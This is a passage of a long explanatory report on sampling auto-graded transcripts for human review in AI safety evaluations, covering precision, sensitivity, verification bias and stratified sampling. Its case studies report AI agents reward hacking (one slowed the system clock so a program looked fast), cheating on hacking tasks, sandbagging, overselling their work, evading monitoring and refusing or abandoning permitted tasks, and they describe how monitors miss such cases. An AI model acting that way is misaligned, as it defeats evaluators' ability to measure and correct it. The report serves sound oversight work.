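# Choosing which automatically graded transcripts humans should check in AI safety evaluations

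## Automated graders, flags and the purposes of human review

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or tends to do something its developers and users would not want. Many current evaluations test agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls and, where the developer exposes it, its written reasoning. A single evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts. Evaluators therefore use a second automated system, the grader, to score all of them for the failure they are looking for, and people then check some of the results.

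What reviewers can learn depends on which transcripts they read. A team that reads only the most alarming ones may confirm that a model cheated in those runs but still have little idea how often it cheats. Choosing transcripts is a sampling problem, and much of the statistics for it was developed before language models, in medical testing, auditing and survey research.

### Why people cannot read everything

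For *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025), researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had nine models attempt each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. (The puzzles were "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent hunts for a hidden string called a flag, which is unrelated to the flags a grader raises.) Most transcripts ran to between 100 and 800 messages, and many exceeded 10,000 words. If each had 10,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes per transcript and about 4,260 hours for the whole set, or roughly two years of full-time reading.

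Reading the transcripts matters because the headline score can hide what happened. In about 30% of its attempts, one anonymised model in the study, B4, produced transcripts of about 800 messages, and nearly all of its messages in them were variants of the same refusal. These runs counted as unsolved puzzles in the pass rate, although the model had never tried to solve them.

UK AISI's researchers read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks by hand, ran keyword searches, and then had a language model look for particular statements in a subset of the transcripts. Scanning ten failed attempts from each of the nine models cost about £30 per statement. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would cost around £2,100 per statement, and probably less, since failed attempts tend to be the longest. That is much less than two years of a person's time would cost, but someone still has to check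 whether the scans are right. The researchers spot-checked positive and negative results and wrote that statistical validation would have been better. They also suggested that a future protocol could use sampling to put bounds on how common a feature is across the full set.

### From transcript to score to flag

A grader is usually a language model given a rubric, which is a written description of the failure with examples of what counts and what does not. Researchers also call it a judge, monitor, scanner or autograder. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, built a grader to search its old evaluation logs for cheating, such as an agent looking up the answer to a task online. CAISI had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript.

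CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a fairly typical design. Three different language models receive the same prompt, which contains the transcript, a rubric listing the known ways to cheat on that benchmark plus an "other" category, and background that the transcript may not reveal, including the original score and the intended solution. Each model returns the categories that apply, a justification, the numbers of the relevant messages and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported the detections whose average confidence was at least 5.

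The score is the grader's estimate of how likely a transcript is to show the failure, and the threshold is the score at or above which the grader flags the transcript. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also sends more false alarms to human reviewers. Some graders give no score. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the research organisation Transluce of 8,600 coding sessions, used a grader that returned a yes-or-no verdict on each behaviour, with separate marks for a "tough call" and for severe cases.

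### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a grader has scored 10,000 transcripts from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5, and the scores fall into four bands.

| Score band | Transcripts | True failures | Failures as a share of the band | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 200 | 120 | 60% | yes |
| 0.5 to below 0.8 | 200 | 40 | 20% | yes |
| 0.2 to below 0.5 | 600 | 18 | 3% | no |
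| Below 0.2 | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | no |
| All | 10,000 | 223 | 2.23% | 400 |

An evaluator would know how many transcripts were in each band once the grader finished. The failure counts would stay unknown unless people read all 10,000 transcripts, and the reviewers in this example have time for 400.

The grader ranks transcripts sensibly, since the share of failures rises with the score, but its scores are not probabilities. Only 20% of transcripts scored between 0.5 and 0.8 are failures. If the grader were well calibrated, meaning that its scores matched observed frequencies, the share would be between 50% and 80%. The bottom band also deserves attention because it holds 45 failures, more than the 40 in the band just above the threshold. Each transcript in the bottom band is very unlikely to be a failure, but the band is so large that the failures add up.

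### The grader's verdict against the human label

Evaluators check a grader by comparing its verdict on each transcript with a reference label, a human verdict that they treat as correct even though people also make mistakes. Each transcript then falls into one of four cells, depending on the grader's verdict and the label.

| | Label: failure | Label: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 240 | 400 |
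| Not flagged | 63 | 9,537 | 9,600 |
| Total | 223 | 9,777 | 10,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- The failure rate is the share of all transcripts that truly show the failure: 223 / 10,000 = 2.23%.
- Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are true failures: 160 / 400 = 40%.
- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true failures that the grader flags: 160 / 223 = 71.7%.
- Specificity is the share of transcripts without a failure that the grader leaves unflagged: 9,537 / 9,777 = 97.5%.

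The flag rate, 400 / 10,000 = 4%, is the only rate in the example that an evaluator can compute without reading any transcripts. It is nearly twice the failure rate.

Sensitivity and specificity come from medicine. Here, the grader corresponds to the diagnostic test and a failure corresponds to the disease. Both measures are needed because, as University of York's *Interpretation of Diagnostic Tests* explains, a test must both identify people who have the disease and exclude those who do not, and no single index covers both. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute when failures are rare. The grader in the example gives the right verdict on 97.0% of transcripts, while a grader that flagged nothing would be right on 97.8%.

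Sensitivity and specificity do not tell a reviewer how likely a flag is to be right, which is what a reviewer with a flagged transcript most wants to know. *Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994) made this point to doctors, explaining that the probability that a test result is correct has to be worked out starting from the test results. In the table, the grader's specificity is 97.5%, but the remaining 2.5% applies to 9,777 transcripts that contain no failure, so false flags outnumber true ones by 240 to 160. If the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, ran on a model that failed in 10% of runs, its precision would rise from 40% to about 76%. A precision figure measured on one model therefore does not carry over to another model with a different failure rate.

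Published graders err in both directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four of them with majority human labels on 596 model responses to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. A classifier built for the job had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835. Three small general-purpose language models had a precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but a recall between 0.06 and 0.65. One of them was right in 94% of its flags but missed about five in six harmful responses. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found the opposite pattern. In a human annotator's audit of 855 pairs of responses, the grader had a recall of 0.95 to 1.00 but a precision of only 0.50 to 0.69. All five graders date from 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the best graders now. They do show that one cannot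 assume in advance whether a grader will mostly miss problems or mostly raise false alarms.

A grader's tendency to over-flag or under-flag biases its flag rate. On any one set of transcripts, the flag rate divided by the failure rate equals sensitivity divided by precision, because sensitivity and precision both have the number of correct flags as their numerator. For the jailbreak classifier the ratio is 1.17, so its flag rate modestly overstates the failure rate. For the language model with a precision of 0.94 and a sensitivity of 0.17, the ratio is below 0.2, so its flag rate is less than a fifth of the true failure rate.

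### Three purposes of review

Evaluators read graded transcripts to confirm individual findings, to measure a failure rate and to fix the grader. The same set of transcripts rarely suits all three purposes.

A finding in this sense is a claim about one particular run, for example that an agent solved a puzzle by copying the answer from a website. CAISI reported three such cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for OpenAI's o3 on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and its staff checked by hand every case of successful cheating that it reported. For this purpose, reviewers should read every flagged transcript that the evaluator means to report, with no random selection. In the worked example, they would read all 400 flags, confirm 160 and dismiss 240. They would not see the 63 failures that the grader did not flag. CAISI warned that false negatives were still possible and that its charts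 showed detections by its tool, not absolute claims about any model.

A failure rate describes all the transcripts, so the sample used to estimate it must come from all of them. Auditors have long followed a similar rule. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, lets an auditor test every item, select specific items (such as suspicious or unusual ones) or draw a sample, depending on the objective. Results from the specific items "cannot be projected to the entire population". An evaluator who wants a rate must likewise give every transcript, flagged or not, a known chance of selection (its inclusion probability), and must fix that chance before anyone starts reading. Such a sample can be a very inefficient way to find failures. If reviewers draw 400 of the 10,000 transcripts purely at random, they should expect about nine failures,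 compared with 160 among the flagged transcripts. But they can estimate how many failures are among the unflagged transcripts only if the sample includes some of them.

To repair a grader, reviewers need examples of its mistakes and transcripts on which the rubric is unclear. Variety matters much more than representativeness here, since one good example of a misunderstanding may be enough to rewrite a rule. In the worked example, false alarms are plentiful, at 240 of the 400 flags. Missed failures are scarce, at one in every 33 transcripts in the band from 0.2 to 0.5 and one in every 200 below it. It makes sense to start searching in the higher band, although 45 of the 63 missed failures are in the lower one and may be of a different kind.

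One sample can serve several purposes if the evaluator plans for it. *AS 1105* allows an auditor to use one procedure for more than one purpose, but the auditor should then achieve each objective. An evaluator can use a random sample to estimate a failure rate, report the failures found in it, and use the grader's errors to repair the grader. If someone picked the transcripts because they looked instructive, the evaluator cannot estimate a failure rate from them afterwards, because nobody knows what chance the others had of being selected.

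### Repair with over-sensitive graders

The fullest public account of repairing a grader is in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Over several rounds, CAISI ran early versions of its grader to find possible cases of cheating, had people review them, and refined the rubric based on what they found. It deliberately began with "overzealous" reviewer models. It made models overzealous by, for example, giving them a crude criterion, such as flagging any internet search, or by giving them the expected solution and asking them to flag every successful solution that differed from it.

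Starting with a crude, broad criterion and refining it later makes the grader's mistakes easier to find. Reviewers discover a false alarm when they read the flagged transcript, and the team can then narrow the rubric. A missed failure looks like every other unflagged transcript, so nobody has a reason to open it. Starting broad replaces many potential misses with false alarms, which take time to read but are visible. It still misses failures that the criterion doesn't cover. Flagging every internet search, for example, will not uncover an agent that cheats by editing a test file.

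CAISI built human correction into the process in several ways. The reviewer models returned message numbers so that a person could go directly to the relevant passage, and CAISI stored the human labels for later checks. It looked for cases where the reviewer models disagreed and used them to rewrite unclear rules. For each benchmark, it built up lists of concrete examples of what to score and what to ignore. Some errors came from missing information. The reviewer models had trouble telling from the transcript whether the agent had solved its task, so CAISI added the result to the prompt. They also raised false alarms about unintended solutions, particularly on hacking puzzles, and became much more reliable once they had the official write-ups.

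One source of false positives was the task instructions rather than the grader. On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known software vulnerability, CAISI had told agents not to look up additional vulnerability details online, although its staff thought it reasonable for an agent to download the program's source code and inspect it. When they rewrote the rules to permit this and clarified others, the number of false positives fell. CAISI gives no error rates for any of these improvements, so it is unclear how large they were or how many failures the finished grader still missed.

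Transluce's researchers, by contrast, particularly wanted to avoid false positives among severe cases. They ran the rubric on 100 randomly chosen sessions, spot-checked the ones flagged as severe and revised the rubric based on what they found. Later, a second language model argued against each severe flag, and people reviewed the disagreements. These checks are a reasonable way to make sure that severe flags are correct, but they give much weaker protection against misses, because nearly all of them began from a flag. The exception was a comparison with a small set of transcripts that the researchers had labelled by hand. The random sample was also small for finding misses. The finished grader reported severe cases of each behaviour in just under 2% of sessions, and at that rate 100 sessions would contain about two of each.

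### The seven-step pipeline

UK AISI, CAISI and several other evaluators have since combined their practices in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends that evaluators define the purpose of the analysis, organise the transcripts in a database, explore them, refine the question into signals that a grader can detect, develop the grader, validate it and use the results. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* confirms that several of these practices came from CAISI's own work on cheating, so *Seven Simple Steps* is not independent support for them.

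The paper illustrates the steps with a case in which models had scored unexpectedly low on hacking puzzles, and the researchers wanted to know whether the evaluation had worked as intended. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that declined key steps as too dangerous or gave up halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" caught a few of these, but it was unreliable because the models refused in too many different ways. The researchers therefore wrote a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and gave it to a language model.

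Validation, the sixth step, has four parts: run the grader, select a validation set from its results, obtain human labels for that set, and compare the two. Dubois and colleagues recommend a stratified sample, which draws transcripts from each of several groups, or strata. The strata should cover passes and fails on the original task, confident and unconfident verdicts, and every category in the rubric. If the grader reports only detections, people must also read some of the transcripts it did not flag, or they will miss its false negatives. For a very rare behaviour, they suggest running the grader on more data, or first running a broader grader and having people sort through what it flags, which is similar to CAISI's use of overzealous reviewers.

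One careful annotator may be enough to label the transcripts when the question is objective, such as whether a tool call succeeded. Questions like harmfulness need several raters. Ideally the raters don't see the grader's verdict or know what result the researchers hope for, and researchers who validate their own grader should put the transcripts in random order. Comparing the human labels with the grader's verdicts yields precision, recall and related measures, as well as calibration if the grader gives a confidence. A stratified sample over-represents some groups by design, so an evaluator who wants these figures to hold for the full set of transcripts has to correct for the different sampling rates.

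In the refusal case, a researcher directly labelled a validation set of 400 transcripts. The grader reached an F1 score of 0.998 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) on whether the agent refused, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. These are excellent figures, though the paper describes refusal as relatively objective. The review also found agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, so the researchers widened the definition of indirect refusal to include them and compared the revised grader with the same validation set. This is a sensible way to repair a grader, but it is weaker as a measurement because the set had already shaped the rubric and was no longer an independent test of it. A fresh set of labels would have been safer, and Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the entire setup whenever the underlying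 model changes.

They found it hard to decide how large the validation set should be, and they list this as an open question. In practice, the reviewers' available time often determines the size. In the worked example, reviewers have time to read 400 transcripts, exactly the number the grader flagged. A team that reads every flagged transcript will therefore have no time for the other 9,600.

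## What is missed when humans read only flagged transcripts

Reading only flagged transcripts saves a team time, because failures are rare and most transcripts contain nothing worth reading, but it misses every failure that the grader does not flag. Reviewers will see nearly all of the failures only if the grader catches nearly all of them. In the worked example, reviewers who read every flagged transcript confirm 160 failures, which gives a failure rate of 160 / 10,000 = 1.6%. The true rate is 2.23%, because the grader missed another 63 failures, which the team could not learn about from the review.

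### How rare failures are

Failures can be rare on one set of tasks and common on another. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, describes models trying to earn high scores by exploiting the scoring code or the task setup instead of solving the task. METR found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large suite of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, the behaviour was more than 43 times as common, which implies roughly 30% of runs, and on one task o3 did it every time. METR suspects the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because the model could see the entire scoring function there.

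Evidence that failures are rare also tends to come from graders. METR's 0.7% figure counts only runs that a language model flagged and people then confirmed, and METR notes that it may have missed some. A low figure can mean that the model rarely fails, or that the grader misses most failures.

Even when failures are rare, the missed ones can be a large share of the total. In the worked example, only 0.66% of unflagged transcripts are failures, but these make up 28% of all failures. As failures become rarer, reviewers confirm fewer of them, so a lower failure rate among the many unflagged transcripts is enough to change the total noticeably.

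### Verification bias

Reviewers cannot test the claim that the grader catches nearly all failures (its sensitivity) by reading only flagged transcripts. Medical researchers have the same problem with screening. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, use the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommended a biopsy, the reference standard for whether a man had cancer, only when his PSA level was above a threshold, so researchers had little information about how many men below the threshold also had cancer.

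Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when the test result influences who gets the reference label and the analysis ignores this. Begg and Greenes described the problem and a correction for it in 1983, and Cronin and Vickers illustrate both with a hypothetical group of 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them and normal in 400. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 and find disease in 50, and they biopsy 40 of the 400 and find disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsy only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so each case they find there represents about ten. Scaling both groups to full size gives about 67 cases with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, which lowers the sensitivity to 67 / 117, or 57%. The specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

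Flag-only review is the extreme version of this, because people read none of the unflagged transcripts. In the worked example, the grader flagged all 160 failures among the 400 transcripts people read, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. It also flagged the other 240, which contain no failure, so its specificity appears to be zero. The true figures are 71.7% and 97.5%. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, checking only the positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. The Begg and Greenes correction cannot fix these estimates, because it needs the share of failures among unflagged transcripts that people have read.

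The review would look the same whatever the other 9,600 transcripts contained. Each row below is consistent with 160 confirmed failures among 400 flags.

| Failures among the 9,600 unflagged transcripts | Precision | Sensitivity | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 100% | 1.60% |
| 63 (the worked example) | 40% | 71.7% | 2.23% |
| 480 | 40% | 25% | 6.40% |

Without further assumptions, the failure rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 97.6%. Readers would reject the upper end only because they already have some opinion of the grader, and that opinion has to come from something other than the flags.

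Precision is the only measure that reviewing flagged transcripts establishes. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values, of which precision is one, stay unbiased if only the test result determines who gets the reference check. Reviewers meet this condition if they read all of the flagged transcripts or a random selection of them, but not if they start with the highest scores and run out of time. Reviewers who read only the 200 transcripts scored 0.8 or above would measure a precision of 60%, when the precision for all flags is 40%.

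Precision alone does not show how well a grader performs overall. In *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), a study of language-model graders in biomedical work, reviewers confirmed 22 of the 31 problems that the graders had proposed, or 71%. The paper treats this figure only as a confirmation yield and warns that "Unreviewed targets are not negatives." The reviewers also added 79 concerns of their own. The paper does not treat those as a count of the graders' misses, because the list shown to reviewers was not an independent output of the graders and nobody had established that the search for misses was complete.

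Medical researchers often overlooked verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had the bias without the researchers recognising it. Another review found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The remedy is to read some unflagged transcripts too, but a handful may not be enough. In Cronin and Vickers's example, if doctors had found one case instead of two among the 40 patients with normal scans, the corrected sensitivity would have risen from 77% to 87%. They also examined a real study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. By their calculation, a single missed case would have reduced this to 70%. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an annotator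 read ten transcripts for each of three graders, including some that the grader had not flagged. The paper rightly presents this check as a way to detect large errors only.

### What graders miss

Developers can also test sensitivity on transcripts they know to be failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for misaligned behaviour by coding agents used inside the company. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4, and people mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4. It caught 100% and 99.1% of cases on two purpose-built test sets. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severity 3, it gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of attempts. These figures suggest that reviewing only flagged transcripts would miss very little.

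OpenAI's monitor did worse on harder tests. On 63 transcripts that staff considered borderline cases of severity 3, it gave a rating of 3 or higher only 69% of the time. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, researchers removed each known category from the monitor's instructions and ran it again on examples of that category. It still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3 or higher, so people who read only transcripts rated 3 or 4 would miss more than half of these cases. OpenAI says it is developing extra stages to bring unusual cases with lower ratings to people's attention.

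The result of such a test depends on how the known failures were found. If an earlier monitor found them, they are failures of a kind that monitors can find, so a new monitor may score well while missing the same things as the old one.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a language-model grader for agents that handle customer transactions missed most of the defects that human reviewers found independently. In one comparison it flagged none of 23. The sample over-represented the kinds of conversation likely to go wrong across several turns, so the paper treats the size of the gap as only a rough indication. Two annotators who labelled the same 80 rounds without seeing the grader's scores also found somewhat different sets of defects. This suggests that each of them missed some, so the grader's real sensitivity may have been even lower than the comparison implied.

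### Two methods and an estimate of the misses

METR had no reliable grader when it searched for reward hacking in 2025, so it used two crude filters. On RE-Bench, staff inspected runs with abnormally high scores. On HCAST, where many tasks are scored only pass or fail and so can't produce an abnormal score, METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to read the transcripts and report suspected cheating. Both filters had very high false-positive rates, and METR used them only to narrow the set of runs that people would read.

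The score filter flagged only high-scoring runs, so it missed failed attempts to cheat. In three families of tasks where high-scoring runs contained reward hacking, METR's staff read every run. They found far more examples than the filter had, because many attempts had failed. If they had read only the flagged runs, they would have had a reasonable list of successful hacks but a poor idea of how often the model tried to cheat.

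METR also ran both filters on one set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both filters found the same two hacks, the monitor alone found two more, and the score filter alone found one. METR concluded that its overall count might be a significant underestimate.

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, turns this kind of overlap into a number. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. In METR's case, the score filter found three hacks, and the monitor had found two of those three. This suggests that the monitor finds about two-thirds of all hacks. It found four, so the estimated total is 4 ÷ (2/3), or

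4 × 3 / 2 = 6.

METR's staff had seen five, so they missed an estimated one. The numbers are so small that this estimate is little more than an illustration. If the two filters had still found four and three hacks but only one in common, the estimated total would have been 12.

The more serious problem is that the formula assumes independence, meaning that a hack found by one method is no more likely to be found by the other. A larger dataset would not fix this. The assumption is probably false here, because a run with an impossible score often contains blatant cheating, such as replacing the scoring function, which a monitor detects more easily than a subtle attempt. This would make the overlap too large and the estimate of the total too low.

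Suppose 100 runs contain hacks, 50 blatant and 50 subtle, and each method finds 80% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 45 hacks, and on average they share 32.5. The formula gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62, although the true number is 100. The estimate completely leaves out any hacks that neither method can detect, because they add nothing to any of the three counts. Agreement between two methods is therefore only weak evidence that few hacks remain, though disagreement is good evidence that both miss some.

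METR tried a small check of unflagged cases in a pilot with OpenAI. It wrote a classifier to detect reward hacking in o3's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones from the rest. METR confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking in the flagged cases. Ten random cases were too few to show how much the classifier missed. Even if all ten were clean, it would have been hard to rule out reward hacking in a quarter of the remaining queries.

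### The unreviewed transcripts in MALT

METR later built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, to check how well its monitors worked. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts. They judged 1,014 to be benign and found a behaviour of interest, such as reward hacking or giving up early, in 1,676. METR had produced 1,505 of those by instructing a model to misbehave, which leaves 171 natural examples. The other 8,229 transcripts are "presumed benign" because METR's searches found nothing in them, but nobody had checked them thoroughly.

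METR expects about 6% of the presumed benign transcripts to be mislabeled. That would be around 490 transcripts, nearly three times the number of natural examples it confirmed.

METR says that the 6% is based on the reviewed set but does not give the calculation. Its published counts suggest that the figure may come from two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. People reviewed 1,053 of their runs, almost all of those in the dataset, and 65 (6.2%) carried a label for some behaviour. If the figure does come from these runs, METR applied a rate from two models to an unreviewed set that contains only four of their runs. Most of that set comes from older models, such as o1-preview and several versions of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which may have misbehaved more or less often. METR had also searched the dataset for reward hacking, which would have removed some failures from the unreviewed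 set. The real figure could be well above or below 6%.

METR warns against treating label frequencies in MALT as base rates, because the way it chose transcripts for review distorts them. The 171 natural examples are 1.8% of the 9,414 transcripts in which METR had not told the model to misbehave. If 6% of the transcripts presumed benign also contain some behaviour of interest, the share rises to about 7%. Neither figure is a sound estimate for any particular model, but the difference between them shows how much unread transcripts can change the estimated share.

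The reviewed part of MALT does allow a test of the monitors. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of runs during an evaluation. At that false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Detection rates may well be lower in real use, because METR's searches had already found the reward hacking in this test, and most of the sandbagging came from models that were instructed to sandbag and often did so obviously.

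Some of the misses were also obvious. In one run, an agent asked to speed up a program replaced the computer's clock with one that ran a thousand times slower, so that the program appeared to finish almost immediately. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 out of 10, with the explanation that the agent had not manipulated any timers. Since 0 was the lowest possible score, lowering the threshold for flagging would not have helped.

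### UK AISI's cheating rates

The same questions apply to current models. For UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), researchers ran a monitor over transcripts from the institute's hacking evaluations and counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the cheating rates.

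| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 is 67 out of 475 runs, and the other percentages also fit a total of 475. At these rates, cheating was not rare for any of the five models.

UK AISI's researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. They describe the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases, which is right as long as few of the flags are false alarms.

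Lower bounds are harder to use for comparing models. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.4's cheating but only half of Claude Mythos Preview's, the true cheating rate would be about 16% of runs for both. The models cheated in different ways, some of which are probably easier to spot, though there is no particular reason to think that the monitor was that uneven. A model's written reasoning may not help. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for the cheating action in 87% of cases and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised action in 40%. These percentages cover only cheating that the monitor caught, so the true shares are higher if silent cheating is harder to catch.

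UK AISI also says that its staff manually review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes and that, to the best of their knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the reported results. This claim is easier to check than a cheating rate, because only a successful run can inflate a score. Reviewers who read every successful run, flagged or not, would see every case where cheating could have inflated a score.

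Reviewers would still have to recognise the cheating. METR found this easy when a model described its strategy openly, but in other cases reviewers needed to know the task well and read the code carefully. AISI warns that manual review and monitoring may both become less effective as models become more capable. AISI's claim about cheating covers only what its reviewers could identify, and it cannot count the rest.

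### Checks that only work in one direction

A team can also distort its results by checking some of the grader's verdicts more strictly than others. Transluce's study of coding agents used a second model to generate arguments against every severe flag, but not to generate arguments for adding severe flags to other sessions, so the check could only reduce the number of severe cases or leave it unchanged.

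The rubric also ruled out a severe rating when the transcript left the matter unclear. Both choices make the final rates (1.9% of sessions for severe evasion of monitoring and 1.8% for severe overselling of the agent's work) more likely to be too low than too high. The grader also probably missed some kinds of cases more often than others. The researchers found it harder to detect agents that misled people by leaving something out, because the grader had to check the entire transcript for an action that never happened.

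Suppose the team in the worked example adds a second grader, which dismisses 200 of the 240 false alarms but mistakenly dismisses 8 of the 160 real failures. Precision rises from 40% to 79%, and the reviewers have 208 fewer transcripts to read, but sensitivity falls from 71.7% to 68.2%. The team would notice the improvement immediately but could not detect the drop in sensitivity, because it reads only flagged transcripts.

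Reviewers also look more closely at surprising scores than at expected ones. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports how often the model avoided producing disallowed content on deliberately difficult prompts. In the hate category, the score fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 to 0.868 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and traced the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow these requests, but the grader had counted acceptable translations as failures.

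OpenAI handled this openly, printing the original score with a footnote instead of replacing it. But when the grader wrongly passes harmful output, the score rises, and nobody has a reason to investigate a good score. A developer that investigates only disappointing results will tend to find the errors that made the model look worse and miss those that made it look better. The extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.925, the same drop as for hate, but OpenAI gives no similar explanation. The harassment score rose from 0.790 to 0.822, also without comment. Checking a few transcripts in every category, whatever its score, would avoid this problem.

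### When reading the flags is enough

Reading only flagged transcripts is enough when the conclusion depends only on the transcripts that people have read. One confirmed transcript proves that a model can do something, no matter how many others the grader missed. On CVE-Bench, for example, CAISI found that GPT-4o had taken a server offline by sending it endless random data instead of exploiting a specific vulnerability, as the task required. That showed the scoring system had a loophole, and CAISI did not need to know how often models used it before deciding to adopt a version of the benchmark with stronger protections.

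If the reviewers' labels are correct, the confirmed failures also give a minimum failure rate for the transcripts in the set. In the worked example, the 160 confirmed failures show that at least 1.6% of runs failed. That is enough to rule out release if the developer has agreed not to release a model that fails in more than 1% of these runs. But if the limit is 2%, the confirmed failures fall 40 short of it, and a team that counted only them would wrongly conclude that the model had passed.

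## Random and stratified samples of all transcripts

To find out whether the failure rate is above the 2% limit, the team has to read some of the 9,600 transcripts that the grader did not flag. It has time for only a few hundred, so it must choose a sample that represents the rest.

### Known chances of selection

In a simple random sample, every possible set of n items is equally likely to be drawn, so each of the N items has an inclusion probability (its chance of selection, fixed before review) of n/N (Webber, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, 2012). If a team draws 400 of the 10,000 transcripts by simple random sampling, each has a 4% chance. The chances can also differ between transcripts, as long as the evaluator knows them all and none is zero. Statisticians call the resulting estimates design-based because their validity depends on how the evaluator drew the sample, not on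 how accurate the grader is.

Reading only flagged transcripts breaks this condition, and teams can also break it without noticing. If they drop runs that crashed or that are too long to read, the estimate covers only the remaining runs. A reviewer who swaps a tedious 800-message transcript for a shorter one also changes the chances that each will be selected.

Without random selection, the labels leave as wide a range of possible failure counts as reviewing only flagged transcripts does. Nine failures in 400 transcripts would prove only that between 9 and 9,609 of the 10,000 are failures. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such bounds from the much narrower intervals that random sampling supports. If the sample was random, a true failure rate of 50% would almost never produce only nine failures in 400.

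A haphazard spot check does not support the narrower kind of interval, because each transcript's chance of selection is unknown. Reviewers who open whatever catches their eye tend to pick short transcripts, familiar tasks or runs near the top of the list. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) instead used a seeded script to pick the items for checking an automated judge, so anyone could reproduce the draw. The script took 15 items from each of nine models and spread them evenly over the judge's output levels. This deliberately over-represents borderline cases, and the paper rightly says that its unweighted figures describe the validation sample, not the whole benchmark.

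### The simple random sample

With a simple random sample, the estimated failure rate is the number of failures found divided by the number of transcripts read. Its standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically lands from the truth, is

√( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the failure rate and n the number of reviews. In the worked example this is √(0.0223 × 0.9777 / 400), or 0.74 percentage points. (The exact figure is 0.72, because the sample is 4% of a finite set. The standard errors below leave out this small correction unless stated.)

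An error of 0.74 percentage points is large relative to a rate of 2.23%. A team that found nine failures would estimate 2.25%, with a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 3.7%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of reviews, so halving it takes four times as many.

### Sampling by score band

Part of that error is luck in how many high-scoring transcripts the sample happens to contain. The evaluator already knows how many there are in the full set, so it can remove this luck by sampling each score band separately. The estimate is then the sum, over the bands, of each band's share of all transcripts times the failure rate that reviewers observe in it:

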